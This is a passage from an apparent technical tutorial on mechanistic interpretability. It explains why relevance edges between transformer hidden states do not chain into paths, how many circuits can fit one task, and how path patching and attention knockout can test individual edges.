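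Mixing doesn't erase the original token. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden states back to embeddings, then looked up the nearest token in the same input. This identified 93% of the tokens correctly, even from the last layer.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers to read nearby tokens from the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a long word or a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it, but there was no such drop at other positions. The researchers suspect that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name. An arrow from "Wars" at layer 16 may therefore reflect the meaning of "Star Wars" more than the meaning of "wars".

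Strictly speaking, even these tokens can still be recovered. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost all parameter settings, two different prompts never produce the same final hidden state at the last position. The paper's algorithm recovers a prompt exactly from one layer's hidden states by trying candidate tokens at each position in turn. If the whole prompt is always recoverable, finding a token in a hidden state is no evidence that later layers use it.

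An arrow's token label can be misleading about what the arrow carries. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in hidden states that represents positive or negative sentiment. Removing it everywhere eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews, and removing it only at the commas eliminated 36%. The hidden states at the commas contained the sentiment of other words, so an arrow from a comma could carry the meaning of "horrible".

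### A path that doesn't exist

Mixing causes no problems when we look at edges one at a time, but it does when we join them. Suppose the source layer has the states a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) at two positions. Attention adds them at a third position, so the middle state there is k = (1, 1). In the target layer, position j1 uses only the first number in k, and position j2 uses only the second. The score being explained is the sum of these two numbers, which is 2. The example leaves out the residual stream to stay small.

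The map from the source layer to the middle layer has two edges, a → k and b → k, each with a relevance of 1. The map from the middle layer to the target layer also has two edges with a relevance of 1, k → j1 and k → j2. j2 depends only on the number that k received from b, but joining the edges also gives a path from a through k to j2.

One might try to be more careful by multiplying shares. Since a supplies half of k's relevance, it would get half of each edge that leaves k:

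| Pair | Edges along the chain | Multiplied shares | Direct map from source to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → j1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a → j2 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b → j1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b → j2 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The shares add up to the right total, but all four are wrong. Rollout and ALTI, which multiply tables from successive layers, can produce the same error.

A chain can also miss a path that exists. Suppose a = (3, 3) is the only source, so k = (3, 3), and the score is what j1 reads minus what j2 reads. The gradient at k is (1, −1), so the edge a → k has a relevance of 3 − 3 = 0, and pruning would delete it. The direct map has an edge of 3 from a to j1 and one of −3 from a to j2, because a supplied everything that j1 and j2 read.

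### Why edges don't chain

To see what goes wrong in general, let m be a layer between s and t, and k a position in it. Two vectors describe what passes through k:

- v(k,i) = J(k,i) h_s(i) is the part of the middle state that source position i supplied.
- u(j,k) = J(j,k)ᵀ g(j) is the gradient at k that comes from target position j alone.

As before, J stands for the derivatives between two hidden states under the chosen backward rules. The relevance that passes from j through k to i is the dot product of the two vectors:

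R(j,k,i) = u(j,k) · v(k,i)

The edges in the two adjacent maps are sums of these values:

A(k,i) = Σ_j R(j,k,i)

A(j,k) = Σ_i R(j,k,i)

The second equation assumes that row j has no gap at k, which AttnLRP doesn't guarantee. Each middle position has a table of R values, but the adjacent maps give only the table's row and column totals. Similarly, if 100 passengers arrive at a railway station from each of two towns and 100 leave on each of two lines, we can't work out from these totals how many passengers from each town took each line.

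Multiplying shares sets each entry in the table to A(k,i)·A(j,k) divided by the total relevance at k. This assumes that the relevance at k splits between the targets in the same proportions, whichever source it came from. The assumption always holds if the hidden state is a single number, but there is no reason to expect it to hold with thousands of dimensions, because different heads can read different parts of the same state.

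A chain is exact in two cases. If k passes relevance to only one target position, all the relevance a source supplies to k must go there, so the path's relevance equals that of the lower edge. If k has only one source, the path's relevance equals that of the upper edge. Self-edges count in both cases, and k nearly always has one because of the residual stream.

In the "First" failure, for example, Tan and colleagues trace the jump at "<<" in layer 16 to earlier tokens. Strong edges into "<<" would show that what it received counted against the error by some route, but not that this material was part of the large contributions "<<" later made to the last position.

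### Scoring a path directly

The simplest remedy is to compute the map between the two distant layers directly, which gives a → j2 its correct value of 0. One backward pass from a target state to the bottom of the model gives that state's edges to every layer below it. Doing this for every target layer in a 28-layer model means crossing 378 layers per position instead of 27. If time grows in proportion, the run estimated earlier at 75 seconds for a 1,508-token prompt on the 0.6B model would take about 17 minutes. A direct edge also adds up all the relays between its ends, so it doesn't show which middle position the information went through, and two relays of opposite sign can cancel.

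One can find the relay by following a single target's gradient through the middle layer. The backward pass for row j already computes u(j,k) at every middle position. Starting the next pass from u(j,k) instead of the full gradient at k gives R(j,k,i) for every source. In the example, u(j2,k) is (0, 1), so a gets 0 and b gets 1. With 1,000 tokens, this takes up to 1,000 further passes for one target and about half a million for all of them, so it is practical only for a few targets.

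Checking one suspected path takes much less work. It requires only one backward pass, however many layers the path crosses, with the gradient set to zero at each layer everywhere except at the path's position. Multiplying the resulting gradient by the source state gives the path's relevance. The paths to check could come from a pruned circuit.

Researchers have developed this idea furthest for graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, score whole walks, which are sequences with one node per layer. They attribute the output to the last step of a walk, then attribute that result to the step before, and so on back to the input. At each step they keep a separate relevance for each dimension, which prevents false paths.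 For networks that are piecewise linear and have no biases, they prove that the output splits completely into these contributions when each step uses gradient times input. They then replace that rule with LRP because real networks often have biases and noisy gradients.

The important walks are hard to find because there are so many walks to search. A 54-token prompt in a 28-layer decoder has about 1.5 × 10²¹ that end at the last position. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that avoids listing every walk. It works through the layers and keeps only the best continuation from each point, so the computing time grows roughly linearly with depth. It finds the strongest walks through single neurons exactly.

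It can't do the same for whole nodes, because the best continuation depends on which dimensions the rest of the walk uses. Xiong and colleagues therefore average over neurons, and report that the resulting error was negligible in their experiments on graph networks. It is unclear whether the error would also be negligible in a language model. The exact neuron-level search would take a lot of computation there. With 1,000-dimensional states, each of the roughly 40,000 edges for a 54-token prompt becomes a matrix with a million entries, or 40 billion entries in total. The strongest neuron-level walk also may not be on the strongest path between hidden states, because many weak walks along another path may add up to more.

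Splitting hidden states into features avoids the problem. Each feature's activation is a single number, so multiplying edge weights along a path is exact in the frozen model. However, this approach requires trained transcoders and produces much larger graphs.

All these remedies still depend on the backward rules. The 0 for a → j2 means that no content from a reached j2, but if the rules freeze attention, a could still have influenced j2 by changing where a head attended.

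### Many circuits for one task

A correctly scored path may not be the only one that could produce the output. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for alternatives. They started with DiscoGP, a method that learns which connections between heads and MLPs to keep. The kept connections must perform the task with all others set to zero, and the rest of the model must fail at it. The researchers call the result a sheaf, referred to here as a circuit. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits.

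For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and their accuracies were at least 91%.

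However, this doesn't show that the model normally uses both circuits. The second circuit works in isolation, but deleting the first lowers the model's accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would achieve, even though 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections remain. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or other parts of the model interfere.

Twenty runs produced 20 circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in any circuit, 11 appeared in all 20. Each circuit contained only about 3% of the model's connections, so almost no shared connections would be expected by chance, and those 11 alone reached over 90% accuracy. Chen, Jin and colleagues nevertheless take the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

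Three of the 11 edges were enough for 86.7%. They lead from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. *Copy Suppression* studied this head, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. With its queries and keys cut off, the head should attend equally to every position, so it presumably lowers the repeated name's score twice as much as the other name's. If so, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut, while the full model also relies on heads that copy the right name.

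Chen, Jin and colleagues also removed these three connections from the full model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is odd because the three form a single chain, so removing one should be enough to disable it. When the researchers banned all three connections, the search found no good circuit for the whole task, but it found good ones for each of the two name orders separately.

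They offer a theorem to explain why such alternatives exist. If two sets of connections have nearly the same total effect on the output, and the model prefers its answer by a large enough margin, both sets give the same answers. The theorem is sound but assumes that matching sets exist. They argue that some must nearly match because there are so many possible sets, but a near match isn't guaranteed on a realistic test. The proof's simplified GPT-2 small has 156 removable connections, so there are 2¹⁵⁶ possible sets. With 1,000 prompts, a match has to hold for at least 1,000 numbers at once, and sorting each into "high" or "low" already gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far more than the number of sets.

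The number of circuits that fit also depends on what they have to reproduce. With a different search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to favour the right name. When they had to match the model's full output probabilities, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%.

### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Two circuits can differ in their connections and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence, and the researchers extracted separate circuits for groups of words that differed in frequency, from rare to common. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found only for one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest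 model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same group also gave different circuits. As a control, they trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected two mechanisms in those models.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Mahale produced 7,561 circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small by varying the search method, the way of removing connections, the measure of success and four other choices. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than by chance. The most common description placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

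The two studies are compatible. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and chose settings that gave accurate circuits, whereas a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections and may capture just part of the behaviour. The mechanisms probably differ in some cases. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, and the two circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs.

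Even a circuit with a perfect score may not be the only explanation of a network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. It contained many circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could fit several interpretations in terms of logic gates.

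### What carries over to relevance circuits

The prompt, score, layers and backward rules determine a relevance map without any search, so two people who use the same settings will get the same map. The overlap figures above don't apply to relevance circuits, because they describe circuits that connect heads and MLPs, usually over many prompts, while a relevance circuit connects positions for one prompt. Makou and colleagues didn't test for specialisation at particular positions.

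Non-uniqueness can still affect individual edges. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a sequence is longer than the dimension of a head's value vectors (64 in BERT-base), different attention weights can give exactly the same output. Suppose the values at three positions are 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an output of 2. If that output is the score, the CP-LRP edges are (0, 2, 0) in the first case and (0.5, 0, 1.5) in the second. Each set correctly describes how the head computed its output in that run, but later layers receive the same output from the head in both cases.

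If a pruned relevance circuit reproduces the model's preference by itself, another circuit that shares few of its edges might do so too. It is therefore reasonable to claim that the path is sufficient, but not that it is how the model produces the preference. Likewise, the model may be doing the same thing on two prompts even if their relevance circuits differ.

Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. For relevance maps, one could change the names or other details in a prompt without moving any tokens, compute a map for each version, and keep the paths that recur. A path that appears for "Tom" and "Anna" but not for other names is a poor candidate for a general mechanism.

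## Testing an edge by intervention

A relevance edge becomes a causal claim once it predicts how the explained score will change when we alter something in the model. The simplest alteration is to replace the hidden state at (s,i), but this doesn't isolate the edge to (t,j), because the same hidden state usually has edges to many target positions.

### Patching the source state

Activation patching usually compares two prompts that differ in one respect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". For a source state, the steps are:

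1. Run the model on the second prompt and store the hidden state at (s,i).
2. Run the first prompt up to layer s and overwrite the state at (s,i) with the stored one.
3. Let the model compute the remaining layers as usual, and record the change in the explained score.

The other states in layer s keep their original values, and everything above layer s can change. If the score falls, the original state supported it more than the replacement did, through some path. The map's prediction for this experiment is the total of column i, not any single entry.

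A column can hide a lot. In the three-position example, column 2 had entries of −1.5 and 0.25. Assume that the score depends linearly on the target states, and set the source state at position 2 to zero:

| Target states that can respond | Change in the score | Matching part of the map |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.25 | Total of column 2, −1.25 |
| Position 2 only | +1.5 | A(2,2), −1.5 |
| Position 3 only | −0.25 | A(3,2), 0.25 |

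Patching the source state gives only the first row, which is not enough to tell that position 2 supports the score through position 3.

The direction of the patch also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain. Noising copies states from the altered prompt into the original run and shows which of them the behaviour needs. Denoising copies states the other way and shows which are enough to restore it. The two can disagree when a behaviour depends on two parts, A and B:

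| Patch | Behaviour needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A | Behaviour lost | No change |
| Noise A and B | Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost |
| Denoise A | No change | Behaviour restored |
| Denoise A and B | Behaviour restored | Behaviour restored |

A relevance map describes the original run, so noising matches it more closely than denoising does. Denoising is useful for finding backups, but it can overstate the importance of a late state. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output restores the answer even if the head's output is still wrong, because the stored value already includes the head's contribution. Likewise, if restoring a state at layer 20 restores the answer, the necessary information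 had reached that position by layer 20, but we don't know how it got there.

### Letting the change reach one target state

Path patching tests the edge itself:

1. Run the original prompt and store every hidden state in layer t.
2. Replace the state at (s,i), run the layers from s to t, and keep only the new state at (t,j).
3. Put that state into the original run, with every other state in layer t at its original value. Run the remaining layers and record the score.

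The change in the score is the measured effect of the edge. All routes from layer s to the output pass through layer t, so holding the other states in layer t fixed blocks every route except those through (t,j). A positive result supports the claim that (s,i) affects the score through (t,j), whether the information reached (t,j) directly or through another position between the two layers.

To test for a relay, one can also hold the suspected middle state, here the one at "<<", at its original value during step 2. If this removes the effect of "brackets" on the last position, that effect depends on "<<". Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that only strengthens or weakens a signal that also travels directly.

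Step 2 produces the new version of every target state at once, so only step 3 has to be repeated for each j. A 54-token prompt in a 28-layer model has roughly 40,000 edges between adjacent layers. Testing them all would take about as much compute as 20,000 full runs, because the average run in step 3 starts about halfway up the model. This is practical for a small model and a short prompt, but not for a prompt of 12,000 tokens.

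The measured effects in a column may not add up to the effect of patching the source state, because the layers above t can respond differently when several target states change together. A large difference indicates that the edges interact.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extend the method to sets of paths. They give each path its own copy of the input, so changing one copy affects only that path. To test a hypothesis about which paths matter, they feed a different text to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same.

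Researchers tested the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, using 100,000 passages. In that explanation, an earlier head copies each token's identity to the next position, and the induction head uses this information to find the token it copies to the output. Keeping only these paths accounted for 28% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths on which first-layer heads pass along information about a position's own token raised this to 49%. The connections in the standard explanation are real, but testing only those connections wouldn't have revealed that more than half of the effect was still missing even with the added paths.

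### Blocking attention between two positions

A third intervention blocks attention from position j to position i. In each chosen layer, we set the attention score from j to i to minus infinity in every head, so the softmax gives i a weight of zero. The rest of the model recomputes as usual, and we measure the change in the explained score. If the explained score falls, it depends on what j gets directly from i in those layers.

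This claim only approximates what an edge represents. Blocking removes everything j would read from i, including information that reached i after layer s, but information from i can still reach j through other positions. Blocking also can't test most of a self-edge, because the residual stream still carries the position's own state forward. It also shifts j's attention to other positions. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids this shift and is the closest match to an edge in a CP-LRP map between adjacent layers.

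*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as "attention knockout". The researchers used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. Each prompt was an incomplete factual statement, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". The researchers blocked attention from the last position to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

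Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, peaking in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the question before it receives information about the subject. A relevance map for such a prompt also makes predictions about depth, which could be tested in the same way.

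Windows are necessary because a model can often read the same information in the next layer. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots, uses windows of three, five and seven layers for this reason. A wider window is less likely to miss an effect but locates it less precisely, so it helps to try several widths.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, show how controls make such an experiment more convincing. They studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. A marker token in front of each option provides its score. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a version they had fine-tuned often chose the option with the right name instead of the right description. They then blocked what each marker could read in layers 14 to 17 of 28:

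| What the marker could not read | Followed the name | Accuracy with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Its own option's name | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Its own option's description | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| The text to classify | 76.2% | 90.3% |
| The question | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| The other options | 71.9% | 90.3% |

The first column comes from 160 questions of types not used to choose which parts of the model to test. The controls had almost no effect, so blocking arbitrary attention in these layers doesn't change the choice. The accuracy column shows that the intervention didn't simply break the model.

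Blocking layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41 points over the full sample of 320 questions, compared with 51 points for the four-layer window. The markers therefore receive information from the names in more than one layer, although layer 16 accounts for most of the effect.

Patching identified the same location. Khan and colleagues copied states from the run with the original names into the run with the swapped names, and measured how much of the correct option's lead this restored. Copying the markers' states restored 4% at layer 12 and 90% at layer 16. Copying the names' states restored 93% at layer 12 but only 17% at layer 20. The information had moved from the names to the markers between those layers, so an accurate relevance map for these prompts would have strong edges from the names to the markers there.

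Attention weights predicted some of these effects much better than others. Across 13 windows, the average attention from markers to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention. Across the 448 individual heads, attention to the names had a correlation of 0.01 with the effect of removing the head. Laya is bidirectional and generates no text. The study didn't compute relevance maps, but its design would transfer well to them.

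### Subtracting one layer's contribution

Since a hidden state is a running total, one can also remove what a single earlier layer added to it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, did this mainly with Qwen3-8B-Base on school maths problems. For a source layer s and a later layer l, they:

1. ran the model normally and computed the source layer's contribution, which is its output minus its input
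2. subtracted this contribution from the input to layer l
3. recomputed layer l alone, and measured how much the update it adds to the residual stream changed, relative to the size of the original update

Skipping layer s would also change every layer between s and l. Subtraction holds those layers fixed, so it measures how much layer l depends directly on layer s's output. A second version of the test counted only the changes at later, generated positions.

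The largest changes tended to come from subtracting the contributions of middle layers. The paper takes this as evidence that later reasoning depends on the middle of the model, and skipping whole layers gave a similar pattern. But the measure isn't scaled by the size of the subtracted vector, so a layer that writes a larger vector would tend to look more important. The results are also presented as heat maps over pairs of layers, without summary numbers to compare with other methods.

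This experiment doesn't test a relevance edge, because it changes every position at once and doesn't use an output score. In principle, one could easily adapt it by subtracting the contribution at position i only, recomputing layer l, and keeping only the new state at position j. Running the rest of the model from there would give the effect on the explained score. This would test what layer s added at position i, while path patching tests the whole hidden state there.

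### Choosing the replacement

The replacement value determines what an experiment tests, and the map's prediction has to use the same reference point:

| Replacement for h_s(i) | What it removes | Matching prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole state | The ordinary entry A(j,i) |
| Mean over many prompts | What distinguishes the state from an average one | The entry computed with h_s(i) minus the mean |
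| The same position in a matched prompt | What differs between the two prompts | The contrastive entry A′(j,i) from the section on misleading edges |

Replacing a value with zero matches the ordinary map but is the least natural choice. Using a mean is somewhat better. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend taking the replacement from a matched prompt, because this keeps the states more realistic and lets the researcher choose what to vary. Replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" tests how the model uses the person's identity. It doesn't test how the model determines that the answer should be a country, because the answer is a country in both prompts.

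The difference between the two prompts determines what the intervention tests. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the right answer and its position. Swapping the first two names changes the position but not the answer. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" removes the repetition that the model relies on.

In a decoder, a matched prompt also can't test edges from positions before the first differing token, because the hidden states there are identical in both runs and replacing them changes nothing. For Tan and colleagues' "First" failure, replacing "First" with "Please" would let us test edges from "First" and later positions, but not from the earlier "<<". Testing edges from "<<" would require a second prompt with different brackets and the same number of tokens.

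### A protocol

In that failure, the edges from "First" to the last position at layers 18, 20 and 23 supported the wrong token. One could test those edges as follows.

The first step is to write down a prediction that gives the edge, the replacement, and the sign and approximate size of the effect. For instance, replacing the state at "First" just below layer 18 with its "Please" version, and letting the change reach only the last position, should lower the score by A′(j,i). Recording the prediction first makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Khan and colleagues recorded numerical predictions before their experiments, and 9 of the 12 they could score failed. They had expected the markers to read the names in the first third of the model.

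**2. Choose comparison edges.** Test the strongest edges, a random sample and some of the weakest. Each random edge should link the same two layers as a strong one and span the same number of positions, because nearby tokens often matter more regardless of their scores in the map. With a matched prompt, the source states of the two edges should also change by similar amounts between runs. Otherwise a random edge may have no effect just because its source barely changed. Testing the weak edges can reveal effects that are missing from the map.

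**3. Measuring the effects by path patching.** The explained score is a good measure if it is a logit difference, which Heimersheim and Nanda prefer because it changes smoothly and roughly in proportion to what each component adds. A probability doesn't change in proportion, since adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Recording both logits separately is still useful because the difference alone doesn't show which one changed.

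An intervention that breaks the model can appear to confirm the map. The score for a wrong token starts out positive, and breaking the model tends to bring the two logits closer together, so the score falls as the map predicts. Edges with negative relevance are a stricter test, because removing them should raise the score, which general damage is unlikely to do.

**4. Testing pairs.** Removing two strong edges separately and then together shows whether their effects interact. If the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, each edge partly compensates for the loss of the other. If it is smaller, they probably depend on each other. The three edges from "First" are obvious candidates, since the last position may read the same information at all three layers. Ten strong edges make 45 pairs, which is a manageable number to test.

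**5. Repeating the test with attention frozen.** The test is run once with the model recomputing its attention weights after the patch, and once with the weights kept from the original run. Suppose the predicted fall in the score for a CP-LRP edge is 1.3, and the score falls by 1.1 with frozen attention but by only 0.4 with recomputed attention. Changes in attention then account for 0.7 of the 0.9 gap between the prediction and the real effect, and other nonlinear steps account for the remaining 0.2. If everything else that the backward rules hold fixed is also frozen, the result should equal the prediction exactly, so that condition checks only the code.

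**6. The report should cover both agreement and misses.** The basic measure of agreement is the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects. It should be computed on the random sample, because a set of very strong and very weak edges would inflate it. The misses are just as informative. They include strong edges with little effect, weak edges with a large effect, and edges with the wrong sign. Repeating the measurements with a second replacement, as Jin and colleagues did when they tested RIFT, shows how much agreement one could hope for.

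These steps show which edges matter, but not whether they are enough. To test that, we can rebuild the run from the pruned circuit. For each target position, we compute the next layer using the circuit's own states where the circuit has an edge and states from the matched prompt everywhere else. For 54 tokens and 28 layers, this takes about 1,500 single-layer runs. If the rebuilt run keeps most of the original score, the circuit is sufficient for that prompt and replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using a wide variety of altered prompts, because a narrow set leaves much of the discarded computation intact.

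### What the existing tests cover

Tan and colleagues' masking test on 60 failures removes input tokens, so it supports the heat map's ranking of tokens but does not directly test the edges. They also measured how concentrated the scores are, and found that the top ten ordinary tokens received 52% of the total attribution with AttnLRP, 51% with CP-LRP and 44% with plain gradients. They regard AttnLRP's higher concentration as a sharper signal, although scores can be just as concentrated on the wrong tokens.

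*RelP* comes closer to testing edges because it compares LRP scores with actual patching effects inside the model. But it patches components, which corresponds to column totals in a relevance map, so swapping the −1.5 and 0.25 in the three-position example would not change the result. Good results for tokens and hidden states make accurate edges more likely, but a claim about a particular edge requires a test of that edge.

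### Limits of intervention

Patching can put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. In a path-patched run, one target state reflects the altered prompt while all its neighbours reflect the original. The layers above may respond to that mismatch rather than to the information we meant to change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) warns that breaking a behaviour in this way reveals little about the circuit behind it. Using replacements from real prompts reduces the problem. So does checking that the model still does other things normally, as Khan and colleagues did.

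Results can also depend on the method. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the measure of success or how the input is corrupted could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. One older method adds random noise to the input embeddings. With slightly less noise than the original experiments used, the model could still give the right answer, so patching had nothing to restore. If an edge matters under one replacement but not another, it makes sense to state which replacement the conclusion depends on.

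Because of self-repair, a small effect doesn't prove that an edge was unimportant in the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. At that rate, a component that contributed 2 logits would show an effect of only 0.6, the same as a component that contributed 0.6 logits and had no backup. The protocol therefore includes pairs of edges and a condition with frozen attention, but neither will detect a backup that works through the MLPs and isn't among the edges tested.
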